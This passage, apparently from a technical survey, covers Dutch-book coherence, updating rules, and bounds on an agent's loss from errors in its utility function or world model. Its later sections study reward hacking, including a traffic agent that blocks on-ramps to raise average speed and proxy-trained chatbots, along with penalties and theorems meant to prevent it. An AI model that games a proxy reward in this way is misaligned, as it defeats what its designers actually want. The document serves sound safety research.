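*Dutch Books, Coherence, and Logical Consistency* (Mahtani 2015) proposes a test to separate these cases from real incoherence. Mahtani calls an agent incoherent only if it would accept bets that lose under every interpretation of the claims they are about, just as a contradiction is false whatever its words stand for. By this test, the Dutch book arguments for the probability laws succeed and the one for Reflection fails. She leaves open whether the one for conditionalization succeeds.

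### Updating from an incoherent start

Conditionalization gives no guidance to an agent whose present probabilities are already incoherent. De Bona and Staffel suggest judging such an agent's plan by how much it adds to the possible sure loss. Suppose an agent has these prices:

- wet forecast, then rain: 0.40
- wet forecast, then no rain: 0.40
- wet forecast: 0.90
- dry forecast: 0.10

The first two prices should add up to the third but fall 0.10 short, so with stakes of at most 1 the agent can lose 0.10 for certain before it plans anything. If it plans to put the chance of rain at 0.50 after a wet forecast, the largest sure loss stays at 0.10. If it plans to put it at 0.30, the largest sure loss rises to 0.23. Planning on any probability between 4/9 and 5/9 adds nothing to the sure loss, because each value in that range is the conditional probability in some coherent set of prices as close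 as possible to the agent's own.

De Bona and Staffel prove that there is always a plan that adds nothing to what can be won from the agent. They call the policy of choosing such a plan "tolerant conditionalization". An agent that carries out the plan has coherent probabilities once it has heard the news. They don't present the policy as a strict requirement. An agent that discovers which of its prices was wrong should correct that price, even if that departs from the plan.

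### The largest sure loss

*Measuring Coherence in Predictive Models* (Reason, Shirvaikar and colleagues, 2026) calculates how much of an agent's wealth an opponent can take with trades like those around the forecast. Let P be the agent's present probabilities for the weather, Q the average of the probabilities it expects to hold after the update, and D the total variation distance between P and Q. In the example, the probability of rain is 0.60 under P and 0.50 under Q, so D = 0.1.

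They limit the bets through the agent's wealth. At every moment, it must own enough to cover the largest possible payments on everything it has sold, without counting on the bets it holds. Suppose it starts with wealth 1 and the opponent multiplies all three trades by α. The trades cost the agent 0.1α. By tonight it has sold a rain bet on which it may have to pay α, so it needs

1 − 0.1α ≥ α, that is, α ≤ 1/1.1 ≈ 0.91.

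The sure loss is then 0.1 × 0.91, or about 9.1% of its wealth. The general formula is

largest sure loss = D/(1 + D).

To see why no other set of trades wins more, let L be the sure loss from any set of trades. The agent considers each trade fair at the time. It can lose for certain only through today's bets on the weather, because it prices these by P now and will later price them by Q on average. Through this mismatch it can lose at most D times the difference between the best and worst payoffs of those bets. The wealth rule limits that difference to 1 − L. So L ≤ D(1 − L), which rearranges to L ≤ D/(1 + D).

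For small D the loss is close to D, and even when no outcome has positive probability under both P and Q, the agent loses only half its wealth. If the woman who ate spaghetti were sure that she would later put the probability at 0.10, D would be 0.89 and she could lose 47%. Repeated use of the scheme can turn small gaps into large losses. If an agent faces a new forecast every day with D = 0.1, and an opponent exploits it each time, the agent has 39% of its wealth left after ten days.

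The limit applies to an opponent who bets on the weather and on the forecast separately. Lewis's original version also requires a bet on both together, "a wet forecast and rain". An opponent who can make such bets may win from an agent even when D is zero.

### How incoherent are predictive models?

Many machine learning models don't update by exact conditionalization. Reason and colleagues therefore wanted to measure the gap between P and Q in models that people use. They could not estimate D without bias from a limited number of updates, so they introduced another measure, the incoherence ratio Ψ. It requires no real data. The researchers let the model predict what it will observe next, draw an observation from that prediction, update the model on it and record how far the prediction of interest moves. After many rounds, each starting from the same model, they compute

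Ψ = (size of the average shift)² / (average squared distance of the shifts from their average).

For a coherent model, upward and downward shifts cancel on average, so Ψ = 0. The agent waiting for the forecast will move from 0.60 to 0.70 or 0.30, a shift of +0.10 or −0.30. The average shift is −0.10, and each shift differs from that average by 0.20, so Ψ = 0.01/0.04 = 0.25. If the agent were going to move to 0.95 or 0.05, the average shift and D would be the same, but Ψ would be 0.05. The ratio measures how much of a model's updating is systematic drift, not how much an opponent could win.

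To distinguish real drift from chance, Reason and colleagues simulate a gambler who starts with a wealth of 1 and bets before each round that the prediction will move in the same direction as in earlier rounds. If the model is coherent, the gambler cannot expect a profit, so the probability that his wealth ever reaches 20 is at most 1/20. If it does reach 20, they reject coherence at the 5% level.

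They applied both tools to many kinds of model on eight standard datasets. Methods that conditionalize exactly had ratios indistinguishable from zero, and the test never rejected them. Other Bayesian methods did not always have low ratios. BART, a Bayesian method that combines many decision trees, had a median ratio of 0.71, similar to two methods with no Bayesian basis, nearest neighbours (0.47) and CatBoost (0.90). Ordinary logistic regression, which isn't Bayesian either, stayed below 0.01.

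Accuracy and coherence often did not go together. On seven of the eight datasets, the most accurate model was a version of TabPFN, a neural network trained in advance to make predictions from tables of data. But on all five classification datasets, TabPFN's ratio was at least ten times that of a nearly coherent method that was generally less accurate.

These experiments involve no opponent, but incoherence can cause harm without one. Reason and colleagues studied models that choose which data to collect next by estimating how much each candidate would reduce their uncertainty. One standard formula subtracts the model's expected uncertainty after the update from its present uncertainty. Another subtracts the same amount from the uncertainty of the average future prediction, Q. The formulas agree for a coherent model because its present prediction, P, equals Q. For an incoherent model, Q depends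 on the candidate, so the formulas can rank the candidates differently.

In one experiment, a simplified Bayesian model started with 25 data points and chose 100 more, one at a time. With the first formula, it ended up with worse data than if it had chosen at random. The second formula removed nearly all of this loss, although the model remained just as incoherent, and brought it within 0.008 nats of exact Bayesian updating (a nat is the unit of prediction error based on natural logarithms).

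The researchers then compared eight approximate models on 1,000 artificial classification tasks. The formulas chose different data in 26% to 80% of decisions, depending on the model, and the first formula's choices were worse on average. Models with higher ratios tended to distort the ranking of the candidates more (rank correlation 0.73). However, the loss from a changed choice depended on how accurate the model was to begin with, and the ratio did not predict it. For example, two models were about equally incoherent, but a disagreement led to a loss of 0.030 nats for one and 0.0035 nats for the other, which was more accurate.

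This is partly because incoherence affects a choice only if it changes the order of the options. If the gap between P and Q is the same for every option, the ranking doesn't change, however large the gap is. When the choice does change, the result depends on the true probabilities, not the model's. Reason and colleagues treat a high ratio as a warning that a model's decisions may be distorted, but they still recommend choosing between models by testing their predictions on new data.

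### Overreaction

An agent can have P = Q and still lose on average. Suppose the true chance of rain is 0.50 and a forecast is right 70% of the time. By Bayes' rule, the agent's probability of rain should rise to 0.70 after a wet forecast and fall to 0.30 after a dry one. An agent that overreacts moves to 0.90 and 0.10 instead. Its average future probability still equals its present probability of 0.50, so D and the incoherence ratio are both zero.

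An opponent who doesn't know the forecast can offer to sell this agent a bet for 0.80 that pays 1 if it rains. The agent declines after a dry forecast but accepts after a wet one, because it then thinks the bet is worth 0.90. The bet is only worth 0.70, so the agent loses 0.10 on average each time it accepts. Half of the forecasts are wet, so its average loss is 0.05 per offer. If the opponent also offers a bet on no rain at the same price, the average loss doubles to 0.10 per pair of offers.

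The agent loses only in expectation. When it buys the rain bet, it wins 0.20 with probability 0.7 and loses 0.80 with probability 0.3. *The Perils of Overreaction* (Von Beringe and Whitmeyer, 2024) studies the general case. It calls an agent exploitable if an opponent who knows the true probabilities and how the agent updates, but not the signal it received, can make its expected loss as large as he likes. One offer that gives the agent an expected loss is enough, because the opponent can multiply the payoffs without changing the agent's choice. This result assumes that stakes are unlimited. An agent that never risks more than 1 per bet would lose only the 0.05 or 0.10 in expectation.

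When there are only two possible signals, von Beringe and Whitmeyer prove that an agent is safe exactly when it underreacts to both. An agent underreacts if its new probability lies between the original one and the one Bayes' rule gives, which includes following Bayes' rule exactly. Suppose an agent moves only to 0.60 after a wet forecast and 0.40 after a dry one. It would pay 0.35 for a bet on rain after a dry forecast, when the bet is worth 0.30, but it would also pay 0.35 after a wet forecast, when the bet is worth 0.70. Over both forecasts the bet is worth 0.50, so the agent gains 0.15 on average. Any offer the agent accepts by mistake after one forecast is a good deal after the other, and von Beringe and Whitmeyer prove that the opponent cannot avoid this by offering more options at once.

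The agent is safe only if the opponent doesn't know the forecast. An opponent who did could offer the bet at 0.35 only after a dry forecast and win 0.05 on average. An underreacting agent also misses some profits. After a wet forecast, it would refuse to pay 0.65 for a bet on rain that is worth 0.70.

An agent can also react in the wrong direction. If it lowers the chance of rain to 0.40 after a wet forecast and to 0.30 after a dry one, it will buy a bet on no rain for 0.55 after either forecast, though the bet is worth only 0.50. With more than two signals, an agent that underreacts to all of them still can't be exploited. An agent can be exploited if any of its new probabilities lies outside the range that Bayes' rule could produce. Unlike with two signals, though, some agents meet neither condition.

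Occasional misreading is enough to make an agent exploitable. Suppose an agent that expects rain updates correctly after a wet forecast but sometimes mistakes a dry forecast for a wet one. An opponent offers to sell it a bet on rain for 0.69. On average, the agent gains 0.01 when the forecast was wet and loses 0.39 when it has misread a dry one, so the opponent profits if the agent misreads more than about one dry forecast in 39. For any error rate above zero, the opponent can profit by setting the price close enough to 0.70.

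Von Beringe and Whitmeyer suggest that this may be why people mostly underreact to new information in simple experiments where the researchers state all the probabilities. They present no evidence that exploitation shaped this habit, and they also cite surveys in which professional forecasters, households and investors overreact to news.

The overreacting agent's other prices determine whether an opponent can turn its expected loss into a sure one. Suppose it prices a bet on "wet forecast and rain" at 0.35, which is correct. Its conditional probability of rain given a wet forecast is then 0.70, but it plans to adopt 0.90 after seeing one. An opponent using Lewis's original scheme can take 0.20 × 0.50 = 0.10 from it for certain. If it instead prices that bet at 0.45, and its other bets to match, its plan is consistent with its prices and no Dutch book is possible. The agent is then coherent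 but wrongly believes that forecasts are right 90% of the time, so it still loses on average to the opponent who sells it rain bets for 0.80.

A wrong initial probability has the same effect, even on an agent that updates perfectly. Suppose an agent knows that forecasts are right 70% of the time but gives rain a probability of 0.60 before the forecast, when the true probability is 0.50. After a forecast of rain, it uses Bayes' rule to raise its probability to 0.78, so it will pay 0.75 for a bet on rain that is worth 0.70. Von Beringe and Whitmeyer note that with two states of the world and two signals, an agent with a wrong initial probability always overreacts to one of the signals, as judged by someone who knows the true initial probability.

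## What does an error in the utility function cost over many decisions?

An agent that satisfies every axiom and predicts the world perfectly can still choose badly if its utility function is slightly wrong. The machine's owner, for example, valued a slow step at 0.5 instead of 0.6 and lost 0.74 as a result. The gap between an almost coherent agent's utility and the nearest expected utility function is an error of the same kind. Suppose the agent's internal model is exact, so only its rewards or values are wrong.

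### The basic bound

Suppose the reward the agent uses never differs from the true reward by more than η, in any state and for any action. The model is exact, so the agent foresees the right histories for each policy and only adds up the wrong rewards along them. Its estimate Ĵ of a policy's value can therefore miss the true value J by at most

η + γη + γ²η + … = η/(1−γ) = ηH.

Let π* be the policy that is really best and π̂ the one with the highest estimate. The agent may underrate π* by ηH and overrate π̂ by ηH, so

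J(π̂) ≥ Ĵ(π̂) − ηH ≥ Ĵ(π*) − ηH ≥ J(π*) − 2ηH.

The agent loses at most 2η/(1−γ). With γ = 0.99, η = 0.01 and rewards between 0 and 1, values range from 0 to 100. The agent misjudges each policy by at most 1, so it loses at most 2. For the machine's owner, η = 0.1 and H = 10, so the limit is also 2. He lost less than that because he underrated slow running by the maximum of 1.00 but judged fast running correctly.

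The limit grows with the horizon because the agent can repeat the same mistake at every step. The total at stake also grows, so the limit as a share of the scale stays at 2η, here 2%, however far ahead the agent looks.

### Acting on approximate values

Many agents never compare whole policies. They store an estimate of what each state is worth if they act as well as possible from then on. At each step they act greedily, which means taking the action with the highest sum of immediate reward and discounted estimated value of the next state. Singh and Yee (1994), in *An Upper Bound on the Loss from Approximate Optimal-Value Functions*, proved that if these estimates are never wrong by more than ηᵥ, the agent loses at most

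2γηᵥ/(1−γ).

To see why, take the state where the agent loses most, and call that loss L. The agent may overrate the state its chosen action leads to and underrate the state the best action leads to, each by up to ηᵥ. Even if it acted perfectly afterwards, it could lose up to 2γηᵥ from this choice. But it keeps using the same estimates, so it can lose up to L again from the next step onwards. Hence L ≤ 2γηᵥ + γL, which rearranges to the bound.

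An agent can come very close to this limit. Suppose a subscriber can cancel a useless subscription for free or keep it for another month at a cost of 1.97. The best policy is to cancel at once, so being subscribed and having cancelled are both worth 0. The subscriber values them at +1 and −1, so ηᵥ = 1. With γ = 0.99, the choice looks like this:

| Action | Reward now | Discounted estimate of next state | Total |
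|---|---|---|---|
| Cancel | 0 | −0.99 | −0.99 |
| Keep | −1.97 | +0.99 | −0.98 |

The subscriber chooses to keep the subscription every month, for a total loss of 197, just under the limit of 198. Values in this problem run from −197 to 0, so an error of about half a percent of the scale has led to the worst possible policy. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) gives the same limit as a percentage, a loss of at most 198% from a 1% error, and calls it pessimistic but finite. That limit is uninformative when rewards are between 0 and 1, because no agent can then lose more than 100% of the scale.

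The two bounds differ greatly even for the same agent. An agent whose rewards are wrong by 0.01 may have value estimates that are wrong by 1. Singh and Yee extend their bound to cover errors in both rewards and values, as (2γηᵥ + 2η)/(1−γ), which is 200 here. But the basic bound shows that an agent that plans fully with those rewards loses at most 2. Its value estimates all come from one reward function, so their errors are consistent with each other. The subscriber's errors of +1 and −1 are not, because correct planning could produce them only if the subscriber misjudged the reward for some single action by nearly 2.

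An agent cannot measure ηᵥ directly, since it would need to know the true values, but it can redo one step of backward induction from its estimates and see how far they move. If the largest change is c, then ηᵥ is at most c/(1−γ). This check would lower the subscriber's estimate for being subscribed from 1 to −0.98, a clear warning that the estimate is wrong.

Singh and Yee add that a small loss doesn't always mean the agent came close to succeeding. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 that is 50 steps away is worth only about 0.005 now, so an agent that never reaches it loses almost nothing by this measure.

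### Why a small average error is not enough

Both bounds require the error to be small everywhere. Suppose the machine has 1,000 settings that never break it. All but one yield 0.6 per step, and the owner rates those correctly. The last yields nothing, but he rates it at 1. His average error over the settings is 0.001, and if that were also his largest error, he could lose at most 0.02. But he chooses the last setting because he rates it highest, and he loses the full 6. If he had picked a setting at random, he would have had only a 1 in 1,000 chance of picking that one.

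An agent that picks the option with the highest estimate tends to pick one it overrates, and the more options it searches, the more overrated ones it can find. Underrating does less damage. If the owner rated one of the good settings at 0, he would just use another.

Ranking the best option first is not always enough either. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) studies programs that improve gradually by shifting towards outputs with above-average reward. The paper shows that if a bad output's reward lies between the program's current average and the reward of the best output, the program can drift towards the bad output and stall there for a long time.

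### Hackable reward functions

A proxy is a reward function that an agent optimises in place of the true one. In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) asked when a proxy can never mislead. They call two reward functions hackable, relative to a set of policies, if the functions rank some pair of policies in the set in opposite orders. They call such a pair a value inversion.

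In their example a robot chooses which of three rooms to clean, and its reward is the sum for the rooms it cleans.

| True rewards: attic, bedroom, kitchen | Proxy | Inverted pair |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 0 | None |
| 1, 1, 1 | 1, 0, 0 | Attic alone; bedroom and kitchen |
| 1, 1.5, 2 | 1, 1, 1 | None |
| 1, 1.5, 3 | 1, 1, 1 | Attic and bedroom; kitchen alone |

The first proxy is safe even though it ignores the kitchen, but only while the robot doesn't randomise its choices. If the robot cleans the attic with probability 1/2 and cleans nothing else, the expected reward is 0.5 under both the proxy and the true reward. Cleaning the kitchen for certain gets 0 under the proxy and 1 under the true reward, so the two rank these options in opposite orders.

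Skalse and colleagues prove that this happens in general. A reward function is trivial if it gives every policy the same value, and two reward functions are equivalent if they rank all policies the same way. If the set of policies contains an open region, in which the agent can adjust its action probabilities slightly in any direction, then any two non-trivial, non-equivalent reward functions are hackable.

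The reason is geometric. A policy's value is the sum, over all states and actions, of the reward times the discounted number of times the policy takes that action in that state. In the space of these visit counts, policies of equal value lie on flat, parallel surfaces. If the surfaces for two reward functions tilt differently, some small change of policy raises the value under one and lowers it under the other. If they tilt the same way, the two functions rank all policies either identically or in opposite order. The same argument applies within the set of nearly optimal policies and the set of nearly deterministic ones, because both contain open regions. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* has since proved a version of this result that also covers errors in the transition probabilities.

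The theorem is compatible with the basic bound because it does not specify the size of the inversions. If the agent misjudges every policy by at most ηH, the true gap and the believed gap in an inverted pair sum to at most 2ηH, so they cannot both exceed ηH. With η = 0.01 and γ = 0.99, inverted pairs almost certainly exist, but none has both gaps above 1 on the scale of 100.

Skalse and colleagues' second theorem is more encouraging. If the agent chooses from a finite list of policies, every reward function has a non-trivial, non-equivalent partner with which it is unhackable. Gradually turning the reward function into its opposite produces such a partner at the point where two policies that differed in value first become equal, because some policies are then tied but none are reversed. The 2022 version required only that two policies on the list have different visit counts. *Imperfect World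 Models are Exploitable* points out that this condition is too weak. On a list of two policies, a second reward function can only rank them the same way, reverse them or tie them, which makes it equivalent, hackable or trivial. The same problem affects any list whose visit counts lie on a single line, since all the differences in value reach zero together. The corrected theorem excludes such lists, but it still guarantees only that some harmless proxy exists, which may not be the one a designer has written down.

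Skalse and colleagues conclude that learned reward functions are almost certainly hackable and cannot be safely optimised. Their theorem does not establish that safe optimisation is impossible. They acknowledge that their definition of hackability also counts policies that score badly on the proxy and well on the true reward, which an optimiser is unlikely to find. For example, a robot learning to wash dishes will not happen to solve climate change instead. How often hacking occurs is an empirical question. They cite experiments by Alexander Pan and others in which optimising a flawed proxy led to reward hacking in five of nine settings.

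### Staying close to familiar behaviour

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, define reward hacking in a way that fits how designers choose proxies. A designer has some ordinary behaviour in mind, the base policy, and picks a proxy that tracks the true reward under it. The definition requires the two rewards to have a correlation r above zero over the states and actions that the base policy visits, but they may differ by any amount elsewhere. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimised for the proxy earns less true reward than the base policy.

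One example is a traffic simulator in which a few self-driving cars share the road with human drivers. The true aim is short journeys, and the proxy is average speed. In normal traffic, journeys get shorter as average speed rises. But the program that maximised average speed blocked the on-ramps, so cars on the motorway moved freely while the others waited indefinitely.

The remedy is to penalise the agent for visiting situations much more often than the base policy does. Let μ(s, a) be the share of discounted time that a policy spends taking action a in state s. The chi-squared divergence between the new policy and the base policy is

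χ² = Σ μ_new(s, a)²/μ_base(s, a) − 1.

Suppose the base policy spends 1% of its time in some situation. If the new policy spends 10% there and divides the rest of its time in the same proportions as before, χ is 0.9. At 50%, χ is 4.9.

Let x be the new policy's improvement over the base policy according to the proxy, and y its true improvement, each in standard deviations of the corresponding reward under the base policy. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that

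y ≥ (x − χ√(1−r²))/r.

With r = 0.8, the new policy is certain to be a true improvement if x is more than 0.6χ. The theorem applies only if the new policy never does anything the base policy never does, because the correlation doesn't cover such cases.

Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, calculate the worst case over all true rewards with the given correlation:

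y ≥ rx − √(1−r²)·√(χ² − x²).

With r = 0.8, x = 1 and χ = 1.25, the first formula guarantees an improvement of 0.31 and the second 0.35. For positive x, both guarantees reach zero at x = χ√(1−r²), so the formulas certify the same policies as improvements. The best of those policies can differ between the two formulas, and in five test environments the policies that Liu and colleagues trained did better in the worst case.

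Laidlaw and colleagues tested their remedy in simulations of traffic, a pandemic and insulin dosing, and on a chatbot, where a larger reward model stood in for the true reward. The table gives the true reward, in thousands for traffic and insulin.

| Training | Traffic | Pandemic | Insulin | Chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base policy | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 | 16.37 |
| Proxy with no penalty | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 | 9.16 |
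| Usual penalty, on unusual actions | −1.33 | −12.20 | −73.4 | 16.81 |
| Chi-squared penalty, on unusual visits | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 | 16.94 |
| True reward | −0.93 | −2.65 | −43.4 | – |

The usual penalty compares the two policies' action probabilities one state at a time. It fails for insulin dosing because giving slightly less at each step hardly changes any single action but eventually takes the patient's glucose far outside the healthy range. The penalty on visits accounts for where these small changes lead. For the chatbot, which gives a single reply, comparing visits is the same as comparing actions.

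These figures are for the penalty strength that gave the highest true reward. A designer who cannot observe the true reward would find it harder to choose that strength. In the pandemic simulation, even the best strength achieved only a small part of the possible gain.

*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) states the general principle that restricting how far an optimiser can move from the base policy also restricts how much it can overrate a policy, provided the proxy's error at each distance has a known upper limit. The paper adds that an optimiser allowed to move further need not do worse, since the policies it can reach may avoid the regions with large errors. Finding a useful error limit for a real proxy is a separate problem.

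### How much a designer would have to specify

A designer could instead try to make the proxy accurate enough for unrestricted optimisation. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, calculate a lower bound on the information this takes. They treat the whole future as one outcome, which alone determines the true reward, a number between −1 and 1. They assume the agent knows its environment perfectly and finds the policy that scores best on the proxy.

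They call a result catastrophic if it falls below a chosen threshold V† between two benchmarks. One is the best average result of a policy chosen with no knowledge of the environment or the designer's wishes. They compare such a policy to an untrained robot that falls over and lies there, useless but harmless. The other benchmark, V̄, is the best average result of a fully informed agent that optimises a reward function unrelated to the true one. They argue that this result is usually far worse, because such an agent can rearrange the world.

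The main theorem makes three important assumptions:

- The designer fixes the proxy before the agent learns about its environment.
- The true rewards of different outcomes are independent draws from the same distribution.
- Which outcomes the agent can bring about is independent of which outcomes are good.

Let σ̄ be the standard deviation of the true reward at the second benchmark, where V̄ is at least 0. Let p be the highest probability, averaged over possible environments, with which a capable agent could bring about any one given outcome. To keep the average result at V† or above, the proxy must contain at least

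(1/p) × D(V† ‖ V̄ + σ̄/2)

bits of information about the true reward. Here D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how different two coins are that land heads with those two probabilities.

In a simplified case, 1% of outcomes are safe, with reward 1, and the rest have reward 0. The outcomes are divided into a billion groups, and the agent will be able to reach only one group. The designer doesn't know which, so the proxy has to favour a safe outcome in many of the groups. For the agent to reach a safe outcome half the time, the proxy must contain at least 2.3 bits of information per group, or about 290 megabytes in total.

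That is a manageable amount of data, but Marklund and colleagues expect the real requirement to be prohibitive. They suggest that describing one outcome for a coding agent might take terabytes, and that a proxy would have to cover millions or billions of outcomes. But the number of bits needed per group depends on how rare safe outcomes are, and may be far smaller than the number needed to describe one outcome in full. If one outcome in 10¹⁵ were safe, the example would still need only about 24 bits per group. Safe outcomes may be much rarer than that among all possible data files, but most of those files are noise, which a designer could exclude with a short rule.

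The independence assumption excludes such rules, because under it, knowing the value of one outcome tells you nothing about the value of any other. A second theorem relaxes this assumption by grouping outcomes into classes whose members have equal rewards. The same formula then applies to classes, with p as the chance of reaching a given class. Marklund and colleagues argue that p may stay tiny, since similar outcomes tend to be reachable or unreachable together. This is plausible for narrow classes. But a broad class such as "the power grid keeps running much as it does today" is almost always reachable, and if all its members were about equally good, 1/p would be close to 1. The theorem therefore shows that catastrophe follows if value varies finely enough across outcomes, but leaves open whether human preferences are like that.

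A later paper by Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026), gives a reason to doubt the third assumption as well. It observes that people have shaped the present world to suit themselves, so the state of the world carries information about what they want. The paper uses this to define catastrophe differently. The new upper benchmark is the value if nobody deploys the agent, and the lower one is the value of a very simple course of events unrelated to human preferences. A robot that knocks over a vase falls slightly below the upper benchmark, while a catastrophe falls much of the way to the lower one. The limit of 2η/(1−γ) applies instead to the shortfall from the best policy, and an agent can fall well short of that policy and still leave everyone better off than if it had never run.

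Limiting the agent's optimisation also helps in this setting. A third theorem in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* assumes finitely many policies and outcomes, and a penalty on the agent for moving away from the best uninformed policies. If some of those policies are really better than others, then for any positive amount of information there is a proxy and a penalty strength with which the agent beats all of them on average. The theorem gives no method for finding either. None of the three theorems covers an agent that keeps asking about the designer's preferences as it acts, because that agent's proxy is not fixed in advance.

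## How wrong can an agent's model be before it prefers the wrong plan?

An agent that knows its rewards exactly can still choose badly if it is wrong about the effects of its actions. The machine's owner lost 0.74 because he estimated the chance of a breakdown as 0.02 instead of 0.1. A mistaken reward adds at most a fixed amount to the error at each step, but a mistaken transition probability can also put the agent's forecast in the wrong state for every later step, so it can do more damage the further ahead the agent looks.

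### How small errors compound

If the model error is δ, the true and predicted distributions for the next state overlap by at least 1−δ. Suppose the real process and the model start in the same state and follow the same policy, with their random draws linked so that they agree as often as possible. While they are in the same state, they stay together for another step with probability at least 1−δ, so they are still together after t steps with probability at least (1−δ)ᵗ. Lobel and Parr prove this by tracking the overlap, while older proofs in effect add δ to the distance between the distributions at every step. The table compares the two bounds for δ = 0.01.

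| Steps | Smallest possible overlap | Largest possible distance | Adding δ each step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.990 | 0.010 | 0.01 |
| 10 | 0.904 | 0.096 | 0.10 |
| 100 | 0.366 | 0.634 | 1.00 |
| 200 | 0.134 | 0.866 | 2.00 |

No two distributions can be more than 1 apart, so the last column becomes meaningless after 100 steps.

If rewards lie between 0 and 1, each step after the two processes separate adds at most 1 to the error, before discounting. The model can therefore misjudge the value of any policy by at most

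B = Σ γᵗ(1 − (1−δ)ᵗ) = 1/(1−γ) − 1/(1−γ(1−δ)).

In terms of the effective horizon H, this is

B = δH(H−1) / (1 + δ(H−1)).

This is the tight form of the simulation lemma, a standard result on planning with inexact models. The older form has only the numerator, δH(H−1). For γ = 0.99, where values range from 0 to 100, the two compare as follows:

| Model error δ | Older limit | Tight limit B |
|---|---|---|
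| 0.0001 | 0.99 | 0.98 |
| 0.001 | 9.9 | 9.0 |
| 0.01 | 99 | 49.7 |
| 0.1 | 990 | 90.8 |

No general formula can give a tighter bound than B, because some models produce an error of exactly B. Suppose a machine never breaks and earns 1 per step, but its owner expects it to break with probability 0.08 at each step. With γ = 0.9, the machine is worth 10 but the owner values it at 5.81, so his error is 4.19, which equals B. The original owner, whose model error was also 0.08, overrated fast running by 3.21.

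Kearns and Singh (2002) introduced the lemma in *Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time* to work out how accurately an agent that starts with no knowledge of its environment must estimate the transition probabilities before it can trust its plans. They limited the error in each probability, and the limit shrinks with the square of the number of states. Later versions limit the error in the whole distribution instead, so the number of states no longer matters. Even in the original lemma, the required accuracy does not grow exponentially with the horizon. This let Kearns and Singh prove that an agent can learn a nearly optimal policy in a number of steps polynomial in the number of states and the horizon.

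An agent that picks the policy with the highest predicted value loses at most 2B, by the same argument as for reward errors. For reward errors, the limit was the same share of the scale at every horizon, but for model errors the share grows with the horizon. If δ = 0.01, B is 8% of the scale at H = 10, 50% at H = 100 and 91% at H = 1,000.

### Why wrong rankings almost always exist

Even a very small error in an agent's model usually makes the agent rank some pair of policies in the wrong order. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* proves that this happens whenever the set of policies contains an open region, unless the agent's model or the true model gives every policy the same value, or the two models rank all policies identically.

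The proof compares the gradients of a policy's true value and its predicted value. A policy's value changes smoothly with its action probabilities, and the gradient is the direction of change that raises the value fastest. If the two gradients point in different directions at some policy, then some small change to the policy raises its true value and lowers its predicted value. Making this change and making the opposite change give two policies that the model ranks in the wrong order.

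The two gradients must point the same way throughout the region to avoid this. The hardest part of the proof is showing that the model then ranks all policies correctly. A policy's value is a ratio of two polynomials in the action probabilities, so a relation between the gradients that holds in a small region also holds for every policy that gives each action a positive probability.

The theorem on reward hacking by Skalse and colleagues has the same form, but its proof does not apply to wrong models because a policy's value is linear in the rewards but not in the transition probabilities. For example, a machine with breakdown probability q survives t fast steps with probability (1−q)ᵗ. The new proof covers errors in both the rewards and the transition probabilities. The paper also shows that whenever a wrong model reverses the ranking of two policies, some wrong reward function reverses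 the same ranking in the true environment. The converse is false, because if rewards depend only on the action and each policy takes the same action everywhere, a wrong reward function can reverse the ranking but a wrong model cannot.

Suppose the owner has two machines, A and B, and the true probability that each breaks down when it runs fast is 0.1. He uses the right figure for B but 0.08 for A. In each plan below, the machines run slowly unless stated otherwise, and γ is 0.9.

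| Plan | True value | Owner's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Both always slow | 12.000 | 12.000 |
| B fast with probability 1% at each step | 11.986 | 11.986 |
| A fast with probability 2% at each step | 11.972 | 11.994 |

The owner ranks the last two plans in the wrong order, but he loses nothing because he correctly puts "both always slow" first. If he owned only machine A, the same mistake would not make his ranking wrong, since running it fast more often lowers both its true value and his estimate. With two machines, he can reduce one risk by accepting more of the other, and he misjudges how much of one offsets the other.

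Wrong rankings occur among good policies as well as bad ones. All three plans in the table are within 0.03 of the best possible value, and the theorem applies to nearly optimal policies too, because they include an open region. Choosing the wrong one of two policies that are both within 0.03 of the best loses at most 0.03 in value. The agent cannot rely on this limit, however, because it has to use its faulty model to find the nearly optimal policies.

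If the agent chooses from a finite list, the theorem does not apply, and the result depends on the list. The owner who compares only "always fast" with "always slow" can rank them in the wrong order. For rewards, Skalse and colleagues prove that a harmless proxy exists for nearly every finite list. Their proof relies on reversing the reward function, but a transition model cannot be reversed this way because probabilities cannot be negative.

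*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* shows by example that no such guarantee holds for models. The agent starts in one of two rooms with equal probability, and each room has a red and a blue button. Pressing red in the first room or blue in the second gives a reward of 1, and the other presses give 0. The list contains three policies: always press the rewarded button, always press the unrewarded button, and always press red. Whatever the agent believes about how the buttons move it between rooms, it ranks always pressing the rewarded button first, always pressing red second, and always pressing the unrewarded button last.

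The guarantee fails here because every model ranks the policies correctly, so the failure does not harm the agent. The paper leaves open which finite lists of policies allow a model to rank them differently from the true model without reversing any pair.

### The safe horizon

Since small wrong rankings are nearly unavoidable, the useful limit is on their size. As with reward errors, the true gap and the predicted gap in an inverted pair add up to at most twice the largest error about a single policy, here 2B. They therefore cannot both exceed the tolerance τ if B ≤ τ, and the longest safe horizon is the one at which B = τ:

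δH(H−1) = τ(1 + δ(H−1)).

Dividing by δ and collecting terms gives H² − (1+τ)H + τ − τ/δ = 0, whose positive root is

H = [(1+τ) + √((1−τ)² + 4τ/δ)] / 2.

For τ = 1, the square root is 20 and H = 11 when δ = 0.01, and the square root is 200 and H = 101 when δ = 0.0001. Making the model a hundred times more accurate extends the safe horizon only about ninefold. A simpler but slightly stricter rule is to keep H below √(τ/δ), which gives limits of 10 and 100 in these examples.

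The safe horizon grows slowly partly because a fixed tolerance becomes stricter as the horizon grows. A gap of 1 is 9% of the scale at H = 11 but 1% at H = 101. If the agent instead tolerates gaps of up to 10% of the scale, then τ = H/10 in the same inequality, and the safe horizon is about 12 for δ = 0.01 and about 1,112 for δ = 0.0001, so it grows almost in proportion to the model's accuracy.

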